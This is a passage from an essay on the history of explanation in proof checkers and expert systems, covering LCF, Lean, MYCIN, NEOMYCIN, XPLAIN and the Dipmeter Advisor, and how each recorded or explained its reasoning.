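Another line of work showed that a program could guarantee its theorems without keeping their proofs. Robin Milner developed a proof checker called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) at Stanford in the early 1970s. He and his colleagues at Edinburgh then built a new version with its own programming language, ML. Every value in ML has a type, such as number or text, and the Edinburgh group added a type for theorems. Only the basic rules of inference can create a value of this type, so a proof-search procedure, however it is written, can obtain a theorem only by applying those rules.

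In LCF, a decision procedure like TAUT could therefore fail or run for a long time, but a bug in it could not produce a false theorem. LCF could discard the steps once the rules had run. Each theorem kept the list of assumptions it depended on, much like FOL's dependency numbers, but not the reason for asserting it. A user could be more confident in an LCF theorem than in a result from TAUT without having a stored argument to read.

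Modern proof assistants combine parts of both approaches. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, stores with each theorem a complete formal proof, which a small program called the kernel checks. Users can use automatic procedures, but these must produce proofs that the kernel accepts. Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem, which FOL's dependency numbers left out. If a proof relies on running compiled code, a shortcut similar to semantic attachment, Lean lists this as an extra axiom.

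AI systems now write many such proofs. In 2025, the company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2026, Aristotle used an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to produce a Lean proof that resolved a problem about factorials posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Nat Sothanaphan then translated the proof into ordinary mathematical prose so more people could read it.

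The kernel's check establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, even if the system that proposed the proof is unreliable. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what the original problem meant, just as FOL's users had to make sure that their axioms were right. The proof also gives a reason for every step, in more detail than most people would want. But it doesn't record the failed attempts or why the system tried one lemma before another. Some systems write informal reasoning while they search, which may give clues about how they found a proof, but the kernel doesn't check that reasoning.

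## MYCIN: answering doctors' WHY and HOW from the rules that fired

Users of AMORD and FOL had to read code or logic, but MYCIN was built at Stanford for physicians, who would want to question its advice in English. It helped to choose drugs for patients with meningitis or bacteraemia, an infection of the blood. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred rules that its builders had written with specialists. Rule 37, for example, has four conditions: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), it is rod-shaped, it can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital. If all four hold, there is strong evidence (rated 0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

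### From a goal to a question

To recommend a drug, MYCIN needs the identity of the organism, so it makes that a goal and tries the rules that could establish it. One of them, Rule 3, requires the organism's category, which becomes a new goal and leads MYCIN to Rule 37. If Rule 37 requires a fact that no rule can supply, such as where the patient caught the infection, MYCIN prompts the physician for it.

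When a rule requires the infection to be meningitis, MYCIN tries every rule about the type of infection, including those that could only point to something else. It continues after one rule succeeds because others may add evidence for the same conclusion or a rival one.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the history tree, the record that MYCIN keeps as it works. Each entry contains a goal, any question MYCIN asked about it, and the rules it tried. If a rule needed another fact, the goal of finding that fact appears below that rule. The tree also includes the rules that failed and why each one failed, which a justification record would leave out.

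### Climbing and descending the tree

Suppose MYCIN has reached its fifteenth question, which is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician can type WHY or HOW instead of answering. This exchange is adapted from one that Scott and colleagues print:

| Command | MYCIN's answer, shortened | Movement in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| WHY | To find the organism's category. It is already known that the organism (1.1) is gram-negative, (1.2) is a rod and (1.3) can grow with or without oxygen. If the infection began outside hospital, Rule 37 applies. | up to the category |
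| WHY | To find the organism's identity, using Rule 3. | up to the identity |
| HOW 1.3 | Rule 27 gave 0.8 for an organism that grows with or without oxygen, and 0.2 for one that cannot grow with it. | down to the rule behind a condition |
| HOW 1.1 | You said so, in answer to question 11. | down to the physician's own answer |

According to Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, MYCIN always interprets WHY as asking which rule needs the requested fact and what goal that rule serves. It prints this interpretation before answering, so a physician who meant something else can at least see the misunderstanding.

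Each answer normally covered one rule, so a physician who wanted the whole argument had to keep asking. WHY could also take a number, which made MYCIN combine several rules into one answer. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* reports that people seldom used this feature, because they had to specify the level of detail themselves.

After a consultation, physicians could ask a wider range of questions, including why MYCIN had not reached some conclusion. To answer, MYCIN used its lists of the rules that could conclude each kind of fact, and its history tree, which recorded what happened to those rules. In one example, a user asks why it ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN finds that only Rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that the rule requires a coccus, a round bacterium. The user asks why the organism isn't a coccus and learns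 that it is definitely a rod. MYCIN could also explain that it had skipped a rule to avoid circular reasoning, and it could print the circle.

These answers are mostly faithful. MYCIN translates each rule into English from the rule itself, using templates attached to the library of about 60 basic functions from which its builders composed the rules. If someone edits a rule, its printed explanation changes too. The weak point is the code that answers the questions, because it contains its programmers' understanding of how MYCIN chooses and runs rules and does not read the code that does this. If a programmer changed that code but forgot to update the explanation code, the explanations would no longer match the program's behavior, which is the problem Swartout found with canned text.

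### TEIRESIAS: finding the faulty rule

A specialist who disagrees with MYCIN's diagnosis wants to know which rule to fix. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis presented TEIRESIAS, a program that helps an expert add knowledge to a system like MYCIN through a dialogue in restricted English.

Suppose MYCIN identifies an organism as *E. coli* and the expert believes it is *Pseudomonas*. With WHY and HOW alone, the expert would have to decide where in the tree to look. TEIRESIAS instead leads the search, showing the rules that led to *E. coli* and asking whether each is correct. If a rule is correct but one of its conditions should not have been met, TEIRESIAS moves down to the rules used to establish that condition. It also shows the rules that could have led to *Pseudomonas* and why they failed. Eventually the expert finds a rule that is wrong or missing.

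TEIRESIAS can do this because it has built-in knowledge of how MYCIN runs its rules. It has no independent knowledge of medicine, so the expert has to judge each rule. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* describes it as less sophisticated than debugging programs with enough knowledge of their subject to locate an error themselves.

When the expert writes a new rule, TEIRESIAS compares it with a summary of the existing rules for the same conclusion. For *Pseudomonas*, the summary records that most rules mention the site of the culture, the gram stain or the organism's shape, and that the last two tend to appear together. If the new rule mentions the stain but not the shape, TEIRESIAS can point this out. This helps catch a forgotten condition, but the summary only describes a pattern in the rules experts have already written and contains no medical reason for checking both.

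### Two rules that add up to 0.8

The numbers in MYCIN's rules, called certainty factors, run from −1 for a statement known to be false to +1 for one known to be true, with 0 meaning no evidence either way. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* describes them as expert physicians' estimates of how strongly a piece of evidence tends to prove or disprove a hypothesis. MYCIN multiplies a rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its conditions, so a rule rated 0.8 contributes 0.4 if the certainty of its conditions is 0.5.

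Suppose two rules support the same conclusion, one at 0.6 and the other at 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 between the current value and certainty, and the second closes half of that gap:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) is also 0.8. A third rule at 0.5 would raise the result to 0.9, and adding more such rules would never bring it to 1.

If a physician asks how MYCIN reached a conclusion, it lists the rules it used, the running total of certainty after each one, and the last question it had asked by then. In an example from Scott and colleagues, the physician had initially given *E. coli* a certainty of 0.3. Rule 21 raised the total to 0.47, Rule 84 to 0.55 and Rule 3 to 0.74. The printout doesn't show how much each rule contributed, but a user who knows the formula for combining certainties can work it out. Rule 84 added 0.08 when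 the total was 0.53 short of 1, so it contributed 0.08/0.53, or about 0.15. The same calculation gives about 0.42 for Rule 3.

A total of 0.8 is harder to interpret, although it looks like an 80% probability. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, MYCIN's builders began with probability theory and gradually rejected a purely probabilistic interpretation. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) later showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. The paper proposed redefining certainty factors in terms of the likelihood ratio, p(E|H)/p(E|not H), which compares how probable the evidence E is if the hypothesis H is true with how probable it is if H is false.

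In one of many possible versions of this redefinition, a positive certainty factor c corresponds to a ratio of 1/(1 − c). The factor 0.6 then corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, and 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Multiplying them gives 5, which corresponds to 0.8, so the arithmetic works. But the probability of the diagnosis also depends on how likely the disease was before the evidence. A ratio of 5 raises a 50% probability to 83%, but a 1% probability to only about 5%. A physician who reads 0.8 as "probably" could therefore be badly wrong about a rare disease.

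Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. MYCIN's rules can easily violate this assumption. One rule gives *E. coli* 0.75 when the patient's white blood cell count is very low, and another gives it 0.4 when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids. Together they give 0.85. Clancey gives the same explanation for both rules, that a patient with weakened defences is vulnerable to bacteria already in the body. MYCIN may therefore be counting one weakness twice, and the printed rules do not show this because neither mentions weakened defences.

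The record also doesn't show where a rule's certainty factor came from. Clancey writes that the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules mix probability with judgments of cost and benefit, so a factor may be high partly because missing the diagnosis would be dangerous. That danger could justify treating the patient, but it isn't evidence that the patient has the disease. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe reviewed the limitations of certainty factors and recommended belief networks instead, which have a similar structure but follow probability theory.

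### What physicians said they wanted

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked whether explanation mattered to the people who would use such programs. They collected questionnaires from 146 physicians, 85 of whom had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 had not registered and were among 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians the researchers contacted. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

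The questionnaire asked which of eight medical uses of computers the physicians would accept, what effects they expected on medical practice, and what they thought a consultation program should be able to do. For this last part they rated 15 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These are some of the average ratings:

| A consultation program should... | Physicians' average rating |
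|---|---|
| be able to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

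Physicians ranked explanation first among their demands, as did the 29 non-physicians who attended the course, at 1.78. The demands did not differ significantly between groups of physicians, even though private practitioners, for example, expected less of the programs than academics did. Half of the physicians who took the course answered again afterwards, and their demands had become stronger overall but kept the same order of importance.

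Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. The survey supports only the weaker claim that physicians wanted explanations when asked in general terms. It never asked them to choose between a program that explained itself and one that was more often right. Its two statements about accuracy were that a program should *never* make a mistake, and a physician could reject that standard while still caring a great deal about the error rate. The questionnaire also didn't account for the time it takes to read explanations in a clinic.

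The sample is another limitation. More than half of the physicians had chosen to attend a course taught by people who developed consultation programs, and the rest all had links to Stanford. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to physicians nationally, but wrote in their recommendations that there was no reason to expect a national survey to differ much.

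The physicians were not judging MYCIN's explanations either, so the results cannot show whether a printed rule would have satisfied them or helped their patients. Wallis and Shortliffe list four purposes of explanation: finding errors while building a program, assuring users that its reasoning is logical, persuading them to accept unexpected advice, and teaching them. Persuasion helps only when the advice is good. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare physicians' decisions with and without explanations, including in cases where the program was wrong, or run experiments comparing kinds of explanation.

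### The rule about tetracycline

William Clancey put MYCIN's explanations to a more demanding use, teaching medical students. He built GUIDON, a program that taught from MYCIN's rules and kept its knowledge of teaching separate from its knowledge of medicine. Clancey reports in *Transfer of Rule-Based Expertise Through a Tutorial Dialogue* that he also tried GUIDON with rules from other subjects, including engineering. He had expected the medical version to be a fairly simple application of MYCIN's explanation facility and was surprised by how little that facility could do for a student.

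One rule had puzzled him since his first months on the project. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why the tetracycline rule was so difficult to understand. In his 1983 article, the rule tells MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. MYCIN can quote this rule, but a student who asks what a child's age has to do with it needs the steps that connect the two:

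1. Tetracycline builds up in a child's growing bones.
2. This discolours the child's permanent teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. A physician should therefore avoid the drug.

None of these steps is in MYCIN, which doesn't need them because they are the same for every young patient. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example in which MYCIN recommends two drugs together for a serious *Pseudomonas* infection. The drugs are combined because they strengthen each other's effect, but the rule doesn't include that reason.

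A physician needs the rationale to know when to break the rule. If an infection might kill a child and tetracycline is the best treatment, stained teeth are acceptable. Someone who knows only the age limit can't make that judgment. The rationale also helps when circumstances change. Clancey describes cases of a fungal meningitis that appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after unusual winds carried the organism to the coast from the San Joaquin Valley, where people normally caught it. An expert who understands how the infection spreads can make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed them.

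Asking the experts for the missing steps would not have been enough. Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reciting steps they normally used. A student's satisfaction with an explanation is also weak evidence that it is true, because false explanations can be useful. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by remembering that bacteria eat glucose. Research has discredited this account, but it still helps students remember the rule.

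An explanation also has no natural stopping point. The tetracycline explanation could continue into how the drug binds chemically to bone. Clancey thought an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something familiar, so few readers ask why black teeth are undesirable. He wrote a small program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program's explanation for the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis was that an alcoholic may inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that alcoholism weakens the body's defences.

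Wallis and Shortliffe tried to adjust the amount of detail to the user. Their prototype gave every concept a complexity score and every user a level of expertise. A near-beginner who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones learned only that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, the prototype added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. A more expert user could ask about the cellular activity behind the bone breakdown. The builders had to assign the scores by hand, much as Doyle's programmer had to specify that individual ballots were details.

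### Strategy in the order of the clauses

Some of MYCIN's rules contain knowledge that the program uses but cannot explain. The alcoholism rule has five conditions, and Clancey's analysis gives them different functions:

| Condition | Function |
|---|---|
| 1. The infection is meningitis | settles the general type of disease first |
| 2. There is only circumstantial evidence | limits the rule to cases without direct laboratory evidence |
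| 3. The meningitis is bacterial | narrows the type of disease |
| 4. The patient is over 17 | prevents a pointless question |
| 5. The patient is an alcoholic | provides the medical evidence |

MYCIN treated all five as conditions joined by "and". If a programmer swapped the last two, the rule would apply to exactly the same patients, but MYCIN might ask whether a toddler had a drinking problem. The order of the first and third conditions reflects the general-to-specific strategy that also explains MYCIN's question about crowded living. Clancey found the same strategy across the whole program when he listed its main goals in the order it settled them. MYCIN established that there was an infection, then what type, then whether it was bacterial, and finally which bacteria might be responsible.

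In other places there is no strategy to explain. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order people entered them in, so it asks about alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543). In one consultation it asked in quick succession about crowded living conditions, alcohol, hospital infection, a throat condition, ear infections, removal of the spleen and burns. A student who assumed that an expert had planned this sequence would learn the wrong lesson. The record shows only the order, not whether anyone chose it deliberately.

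Clancey proposed separating the knowledge around a rule into strategy, structure and support. Strategy is a plan for choosing what to consider next. Structure is the set of categories that lets a general plan find the relevant medical rules. Support is the rationale for the rule. His main example is the rule about steroids:

| Kind of knowledge | For the steroids rule |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Consider factors that widen the range of possible causes |
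| Structure | Steroid use is one way for a patient's defences to be weak. Gram-negative rods are an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis. |
| The rule itself | If a patient with bacterial meningitis takes steroids, suspect *E. coli* and certain other gram-negative rods |
| Support | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria normally found in the body can cause an infection |

The third row was in MYCIN. Parts of its strategy and structure were hidden in the order of its conditions, and its support was missing. Swartout's next program, XPLAIN, addressed the missing rationale by recording it while the program was being built.

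### NEOMYCIN

Davis had already written meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. One suggests that, for a pelvic abscess, MYCIN should try rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. A program can read this preference, but the meta-rule still omits the principle behind it, to consider common causes first. Each disease would need its own meta-rule, and a student would see many separate preferences but no general strategy.

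Clancey and Reed Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, whose meta-rules mention no particular disease. One is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them", which comes after a similar meta-rule for common causes. If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up its unusual causes, finds gram-negative rods among them, and starts to investigate. A low white blood cell count would be relevant, but NEOMYCIN first asks, as a physician would, the broader question of whether anything has weakened the patient's defences.

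NEOMYCIN could explain the strategy behind the timing of a question, which MYCIN could not. For example, it could explain that it was investigating unusual causes of bacterial meningitis after the common ones, and that the question bore on one of them. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels described how the program could explain its strategy either in terms of the current patient or as a general principle. The general explanation is more useful to students, who can apply it to diseases NEOMYCIN did not cover.

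NEOMYCIN could not explain some of its choices. It considered alternatives at the same level of its disease hierarchy before moving to more specific ones, but this preference existed only in the order of the meta-rules. Clancey also admitted that the rules for choosing which kind of evidence to seek first were in an arbitrary order, because he had no theory of what the order should be. He compared NEOMYCIN with other knowledge-based programs of the period and found that none of them represented support knowledge. NEOMYCIN, for example, could explain why it was asking about a patient's defences, but not why steroids weaken them.

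There is little evidence that NEOMYCIN's explanations helped anyone. Clancey's 1983 article reports no trial in which students learned more or physicians made better decisions with them. Its case rests on a close analysis of the rules and on the observation that teachers describe both the structure of a problem and the strategy for searching it. That makes strategic explanation a plausible aid to teaching, but nobody had yet measured its effect. The effort required was clearer, since Clancey's team needed many hours with the original authors to work out what MYCIN's rules were for. He warned that other experts might also need considerable help to classify their knowledge.

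MYCIN had also performed well without any of this. Clancey wrote that its simple, uniform rules made it quick to build and test, and made its medical knowledge visible enough for him to criticise. By 1993 he had become more cautious about what a rationale could establish. He wrote that in the 1970s the group had thought of a rule's explanation as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He now saw it as an account, written afterwards, that helps later readers to interpret why someone wrote the rule and to improve it.

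## XPLAIN: recording why the program was written as it was

Clancey's team recovered the reasons behind MYCIN's rules by going back to the people who had written them. William Swartout, then a doctoral student at MIT, wanted to capture such reasons while the program was being written. In *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981), he argued that existing programs could describe their code or list their steps, but could give a rationale only if a programmer had typed one in beforehand. In his system, XPLAIN, a program rather than a person wrote the consulting program and recorded how it had done so.

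### What the programmer leaves out

Swartout compared a consulting program to a recipe. A cook can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Similarly, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor could recommend good doses without representing why high calcium calls for a smaller dose, so a trace of its steps could not provide that reason.

This gap matters most in unusual cases. Swartout (1983) points out in *XPLAIN* that expert systems rely on heuristics, which work for most patients but sometimes fail. A physician who knows the reason for a heuristic may notice when it does not apply to a particular patient.

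A programmer could type the rationale in as canned text, but would have to foresee every question, and the text might no longer match the code after later edits. The program can also barely distinguish one stored sentence from another, so it cannot shorten an explanation or point out that two explanations are alike.

Describing the code at a more general level did not help much either. When a user asked the old Advisor how it checked for sensitivity to digitalis, it listed seven steps: check calcium, potassium, damage to the heart muscle, blood oxygen, thyroid function and age, then compute a factor. The list doesn't mention that the program will reduce the dose. Spelling out each step would add the reductions and make the answer longer, but it still wouldn't explain why these six conditions belonged together. The programmer had a general idea of what counts as a sensitivity and had turned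 it into six separate pieces of code.

### A program that writes the program

XPLAIN stores two kinds of knowledge separately. One, the domain model, contains facts about the subject, mostly about causes. For example, high blood calcium, low blood potassium and extra digitalis each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disorder of the heartbeat. The model does not include what a physician should do about any of this. Swartout compared it to what medical students learn in class in their first two years, before they watch experienced physicians at work.

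The other body of knowledge consists of domain principles, which are general methods. The principle for anticipating a drug's harmful effects has three parts:

| Part | Content, in simplified form |
|---|---|
| Goal | Anticipate the toxicity of a **drug** |
| Domain rationale | A **finding** causes a **dangerous change**, and an increased level of the drug causes the same change |
| Prototype method | If the finding is present, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it as it is |

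The words in bold are variables. The principle does not mention digitalis, calcium or potassium, so it could serve for other drugs.

An automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the Writer, combines the two:

1. It starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks this into more specific goals, one of which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity.
2. It looks for a principle with a matching goal. If several match, it takes the most specific.
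3. It compares the principle's domain rationale with the domain model. In a simplified version of the model, two findings fit: high calcium and low potassium.
4. It makes a copy of the prototype method for each, with the variables filled in. One copy reduces the dose of digitalis if calcium is high, and the other reduces it if potassium is low.
5. It adds the copies to a tree, beneath the goal they serve, and treats their parts as new goals. It now needs ways to find out whether calcium is high and to reduce a dose.
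6. It continues until it reaches built-in operations such as multiplication.

The operations at the tips of the tree, called the refinement structure, make up the consulting program, and the branches above them record how the Writer derived each operation. The Writer also stores the facts that matched each rationale. Every piece of code is therefore linked to a goal, a principle and some medical facts, much as Doyle's system linked a belief to the beliefs that supported it. But XPLAIN does not use these links to revise the program, so if someone corrects a fact in the model, the Writer has to run again and produce a new version.

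### When calcium and potassium are both abnormal

Each of the two copies of the method reduces the dose for one abnormality, but they do not specify what the program should do for a patient who has both. Perhaps one reduction is enough, or perhaps the program should make two.

The Writer treats this as another goal and finds a principle that runs the checks one after another, passing the reduced dose from each to the next. The principle applies only if none of the findings causes another; otherwise, two reductions would correct twice for one underlying problem. The findings' harmful effects must also add up, so that having both is worse than having one. The Writer checks both conditions against the domain model. MYCIN could count a patient's weakened defences twice, and it had no causal model that could be used to detect this.

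The principle also requires the Writer to reduce doses by multiplication in code it has not yet produced, because multiplication can't take a dose below zero. In one of Swartout's examples, the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 for high calcium, giving 0.20. If low potassium also had a factor of 0.8, a patient with both would get 0.16. Subtracting 0.15 for each finding would instead give a dose of minus 0.05.

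### Asking why about calcium

Both versions of the Advisor ask for the patient's serum calcium, and in both the user can type "why?" instead of answering:

| Program | Answer, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Old Digitalis Advisor | My top goal is to begin therapy. One step is to check sensitivities, and I am now checking sensitivity due to calcium. |
| Program written by XPLAIN | The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. High calcium also increases automaticity. So, as with low potassium, the system reduces the dose if calcium is high. |

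The old answer places the question in a hierarchy of goals, as MYCIN's WHY command did, but doesn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis. XPLAIN's answer gives the medical connection. It is short because the user had just asked the same question about potassium, and that answer had already covered automaticity, ventricular fibrillation and the effect of extra digitalis.

XPLAIN builds these answers from the refinement structure. The opening sentence comes from the goal above the current step. The answer then gives the domain rationale that led to the step, with its variables replaced by the facts that matched, and the last sentence states the filled-in method. XPLAIN needs only a simple generator to turn these parts into English, and Swartout credited the improvement to the stored structure rather than to the language generation.

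A user can also ask for the principle itself. XPLAIN then explains that it checks for findings that cause the same dangerous change as extra digitalis, and that it reduces the dose for each one present. It then lists these findings: high calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle. This explanation is shorter than the old Advisor's seven steps and includes the general principle they left out.

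Record-keeping steps had cluttered the old printouts and needed a separate solution. Whoever writes a principle can label a step as of interest only to programmers, and XPLAIN skips such steps when it answers a physician. The label applies to every copy the Writer makes, so nobody has to mark the finished code line by line. Swartout left open how the system should decide what kind of user it is answering.

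Some answers are no better than the old ones. The program also looks for signs that a patient already has too much digitalis, and asks about a particular disturbance of heart rhythm. If the user asks "why?", XPLAIN answers that digitalis can cause this disturbance, which is highly specific to digitalis poisoning. If the user asks again, XPLAIN answers that it is assessing toxicity and that assessing highly specific signs is one step in doing so. The principle behind that step has no domain rationale, so XPLAIN can only name the goal.

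### The mistake about myxedema

Writing down the principles exposed an error in the old Advisor. It treated myxedema, a thyroid disorder, as increasing the heart's sensitivity to digitalis, as high calcium does, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into the new system, it failed the condition that the effects of the findings add together. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. It does not make the heart more sensitive, so the adjustment belonged in the calculation of how fast the patient excretes the drug. He concluded the same about advanced age.

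This is good evidence that the method helps people find mistakes while they build a program, but it is one case, and the correction depended on a person who was willing to go and read. If Swartout had put a false causal link for myxedema into the domain model, the Writer would have produced a program that used it and an explanation that cited it. The explanation would have been faithful to what the program was built on, but it would have misled the physician about the patient.

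### Gaps in XPLAIN's explanations

XPLAIN records no rationale for its numerical constants. When the Writer needs one, such as 0.8, it prompts the developer to supply it. XPLAIN can print the formula with the old dose, the constant and the new dose, but a physician who thought the reduction too large would find no reason for its size in the refinement structure.

XPLAIN also can't explain the conditions that the Writer checked. A physician might well ask why a patient with two abnormal readings gets two reductions. The reason is that the two effects add up, a medical claim that is in the domain model. Swartout at first thought these conditions mainly interested programmers, but he acknowledged that this was not entirely correct.

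Physicians may also want to know how much a recommendation matters. Suppose that at 11 p.m. the program advises waiting three hours and then giving 0.25 mg. Following this exactly would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m. Because digitalis stays in the body for a long time, a few hours either way make little difference, and it would be kinder to give the drug earlier. Swartout wanted the program to explain this to the physician, but the 1983 version of XPLAIN could not.

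He also proposed that a program could keep earlier versions of itself and explain those first, as teachers often begin with a simplified account that is strictly false. The first Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, while a later one cut it more the lower the potassium was. XPLAIN might present the threshold first and then correct it. A user who stopped reading before the correction would have an unfaithful explanation, because it described the earlier version.

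Swartout's team rebuilt major portions of the Digitalis Advisor but had not yet added the routines for judging whether the patient was improving, adjusting the dose in response, and modelling excretion. The 1983 paper compares the printed explanations of the original and rebuilt programs and reports no trial in which physicians used them.

### The cost of building it this way

Swartout first planned to write the record of the program's development by hand, because he thought using an automatic programmer would be too hard. He changed his mind when he saw how much knowledge the record would need for the explanations to reflect any understanding of the program. Once that knowledge was in a usable form, getting a machine to write the code took little extra effort.

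The method does not help with programs that already exist. One alternative is to analyse finished code and work out which principles could have produced it. Swartout objected that the analyser would need a domain model and principles about as large as XPLAIN's, and that the same code could often be read in several ways. The analyser would also have to guess the programmer's reasons, whereas the refinement structure records the Writer's actual ones. XPLAIN let developers write parts of a program by hand, but it could explain those parts only by translating them into English, as the old Advisor had done.

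Reuse makes up for some of the effort. To cover a new drug, developers would change the domain model and keep the Writer, the English generator and many of the principles. Swartout did not try a second drug, but he had some evidence for this within the digitalis program, where the routines for detecting toxicity used much of the model he had built for anticipating it and required no change to the Writer.

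### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where he, Robert Neches and Johanna Moore developed a successor called Explainable Expert Systems. It kept the division between facts and methods and gave the program writer more kinds of knowledge to use and record.

The new framework added an explicit vocabulary. In 1979, a user of the old Advisor had hesitated over a question about whether the patient's kidney function was "stable", because it was abnormal but not changing. XPLAIN did not try to answer questions about what its terms meant. Even the meaning of "sensitivity" was only implied by a domain rationale, and Swartout conceded that this could cause trouble in a program that needed to define several terms at once. The new framework stored definitions separately and used them to work out which concepts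 were special cases of others. If no method matched a goal, the writer could restate the goal in different terms, for instance by replacing a goal about a class of things with one goal for each member, and the restatement became part of the record.

Developers could also record a method's advantages and drawbacks, and the priorities that applied to a goal. The writer could then choose between two methods for stated reasons. AMORD's rules and Doyle's ordered alternatives had expressed such preferences through the order of the code or the ranking of the options, without recording the reasons for them.

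The best-known program from the project, the Program Enhancement Advisor, suggested changes that would make Lisp code easier to read or maintain. Moore gave it a planner that recorded the purpose of each part of its own explanations. If a user replied that an answer made no sense, the planner could check what that answer was meant to achieve and try another way, perhaps with an example. Developers still had to write down the facts, terms, methods and preferences before they had a program to run, and most builders of expert systems continued to write rules directly.

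### Tracing a failed rule to two numbers

XPLAIN recorded rationales for people to read. In *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985), Smith, Mitchell and colleagues wanted a program to use such rationales to find the faulty belief behind a mistake. They worked with the Dipmeter Advisor, a system from the oil-services company Schlumberger for inferring underground structures from the tilt of rock layers along a borehole.

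One of its rules classifies a normal fault as "late", meaning that it formed after the surrounding rock had compacted, if a certain pattern less than 50 feet long appears in the tilt readings above it. The rationale is that compacted rock doesn't bend easily, so a late fault distorts only a thin region beside it. On the Gulf Coast this region is less than 13 feet thick and lies at an angle of less than 75°. The length of borehole inside the region is the thickness divided by the cosine of the angle, so it is less than about 50 feet (13/cos 75°).

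The team wrote this rationale out as a network of about 65 beliefs, each linked to the ones it follows from. The network has the form of Doyle's justification records, but its top conclusion is a rule instead of a fact about one borehole. Each belief is labeled as true by definition, drawn from geological theory, based on statistics or merely a default. The links also record which kinds of error can pass from one belief to another.

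Suppose a geologist tells the system that it has missed a late fault. The rule did not fire because the pattern above the fault was longer than 50 feet. A component called the Critic works back from the rule through the network:

- It clears beliefs that are true by definition.
- It sets aside beliefs from geological theory, and returns to them only if nothing else explains the failure.
- It clears beliefs whose errors would have the wrong effect. The rule assumes, for example, that the borehole has not caved in. A cave-in would hide part of the pattern and make it shorter, so it can't explain a pattern that was too long.

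The remaining possible errors are the 13-foot thickness and the 75° angle, either of which may be too low. A region 15 feet thick at 75° would produce a pattern of about 58 feet, and so would a region 13 feet thick at 77°. The Critic therefore tries to find the actual thickness and angle from other data about the borehole. If it can't, it ranks the two numbers by the system's confidence in each.

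Doyle's backtracker could have followed the same links, but it would have treated the cave-in assumption like any other assumption it could retract. Here, the direction of the error rules that assumption out as the cause. TEIRESIAS could lead an expert to this rule but had no record of where the 50 feet came from.

Even after the suspect number is found, it may be best to leave the rule alone if it fails only in rare cases. Smith and colleagues call such rules "convenient falsehoods". A strictly correct version would require the borehole to be intact and the fault's angle to be below 75°, but geologists seldom know the angle, so the correct rule would hardly ever apply. Smith and colleagues concluded that a rationale should cover the effort of using a rule and the consequences of getting it wrong, as well as its logic. Their network did not yet do this.

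The work was at an early stage, and the editor that would help users repair a rule was only planned. When the geological theory itself was wrong, the system could only consult the specialist. The team also worried that writing 65 beliefs for every rule would demand too much of experts. They had built a prototype that generated rules from an approximate theory and stored the derivation as the justification, which is close to Swartout's solution.

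### Which explanations change people's minds

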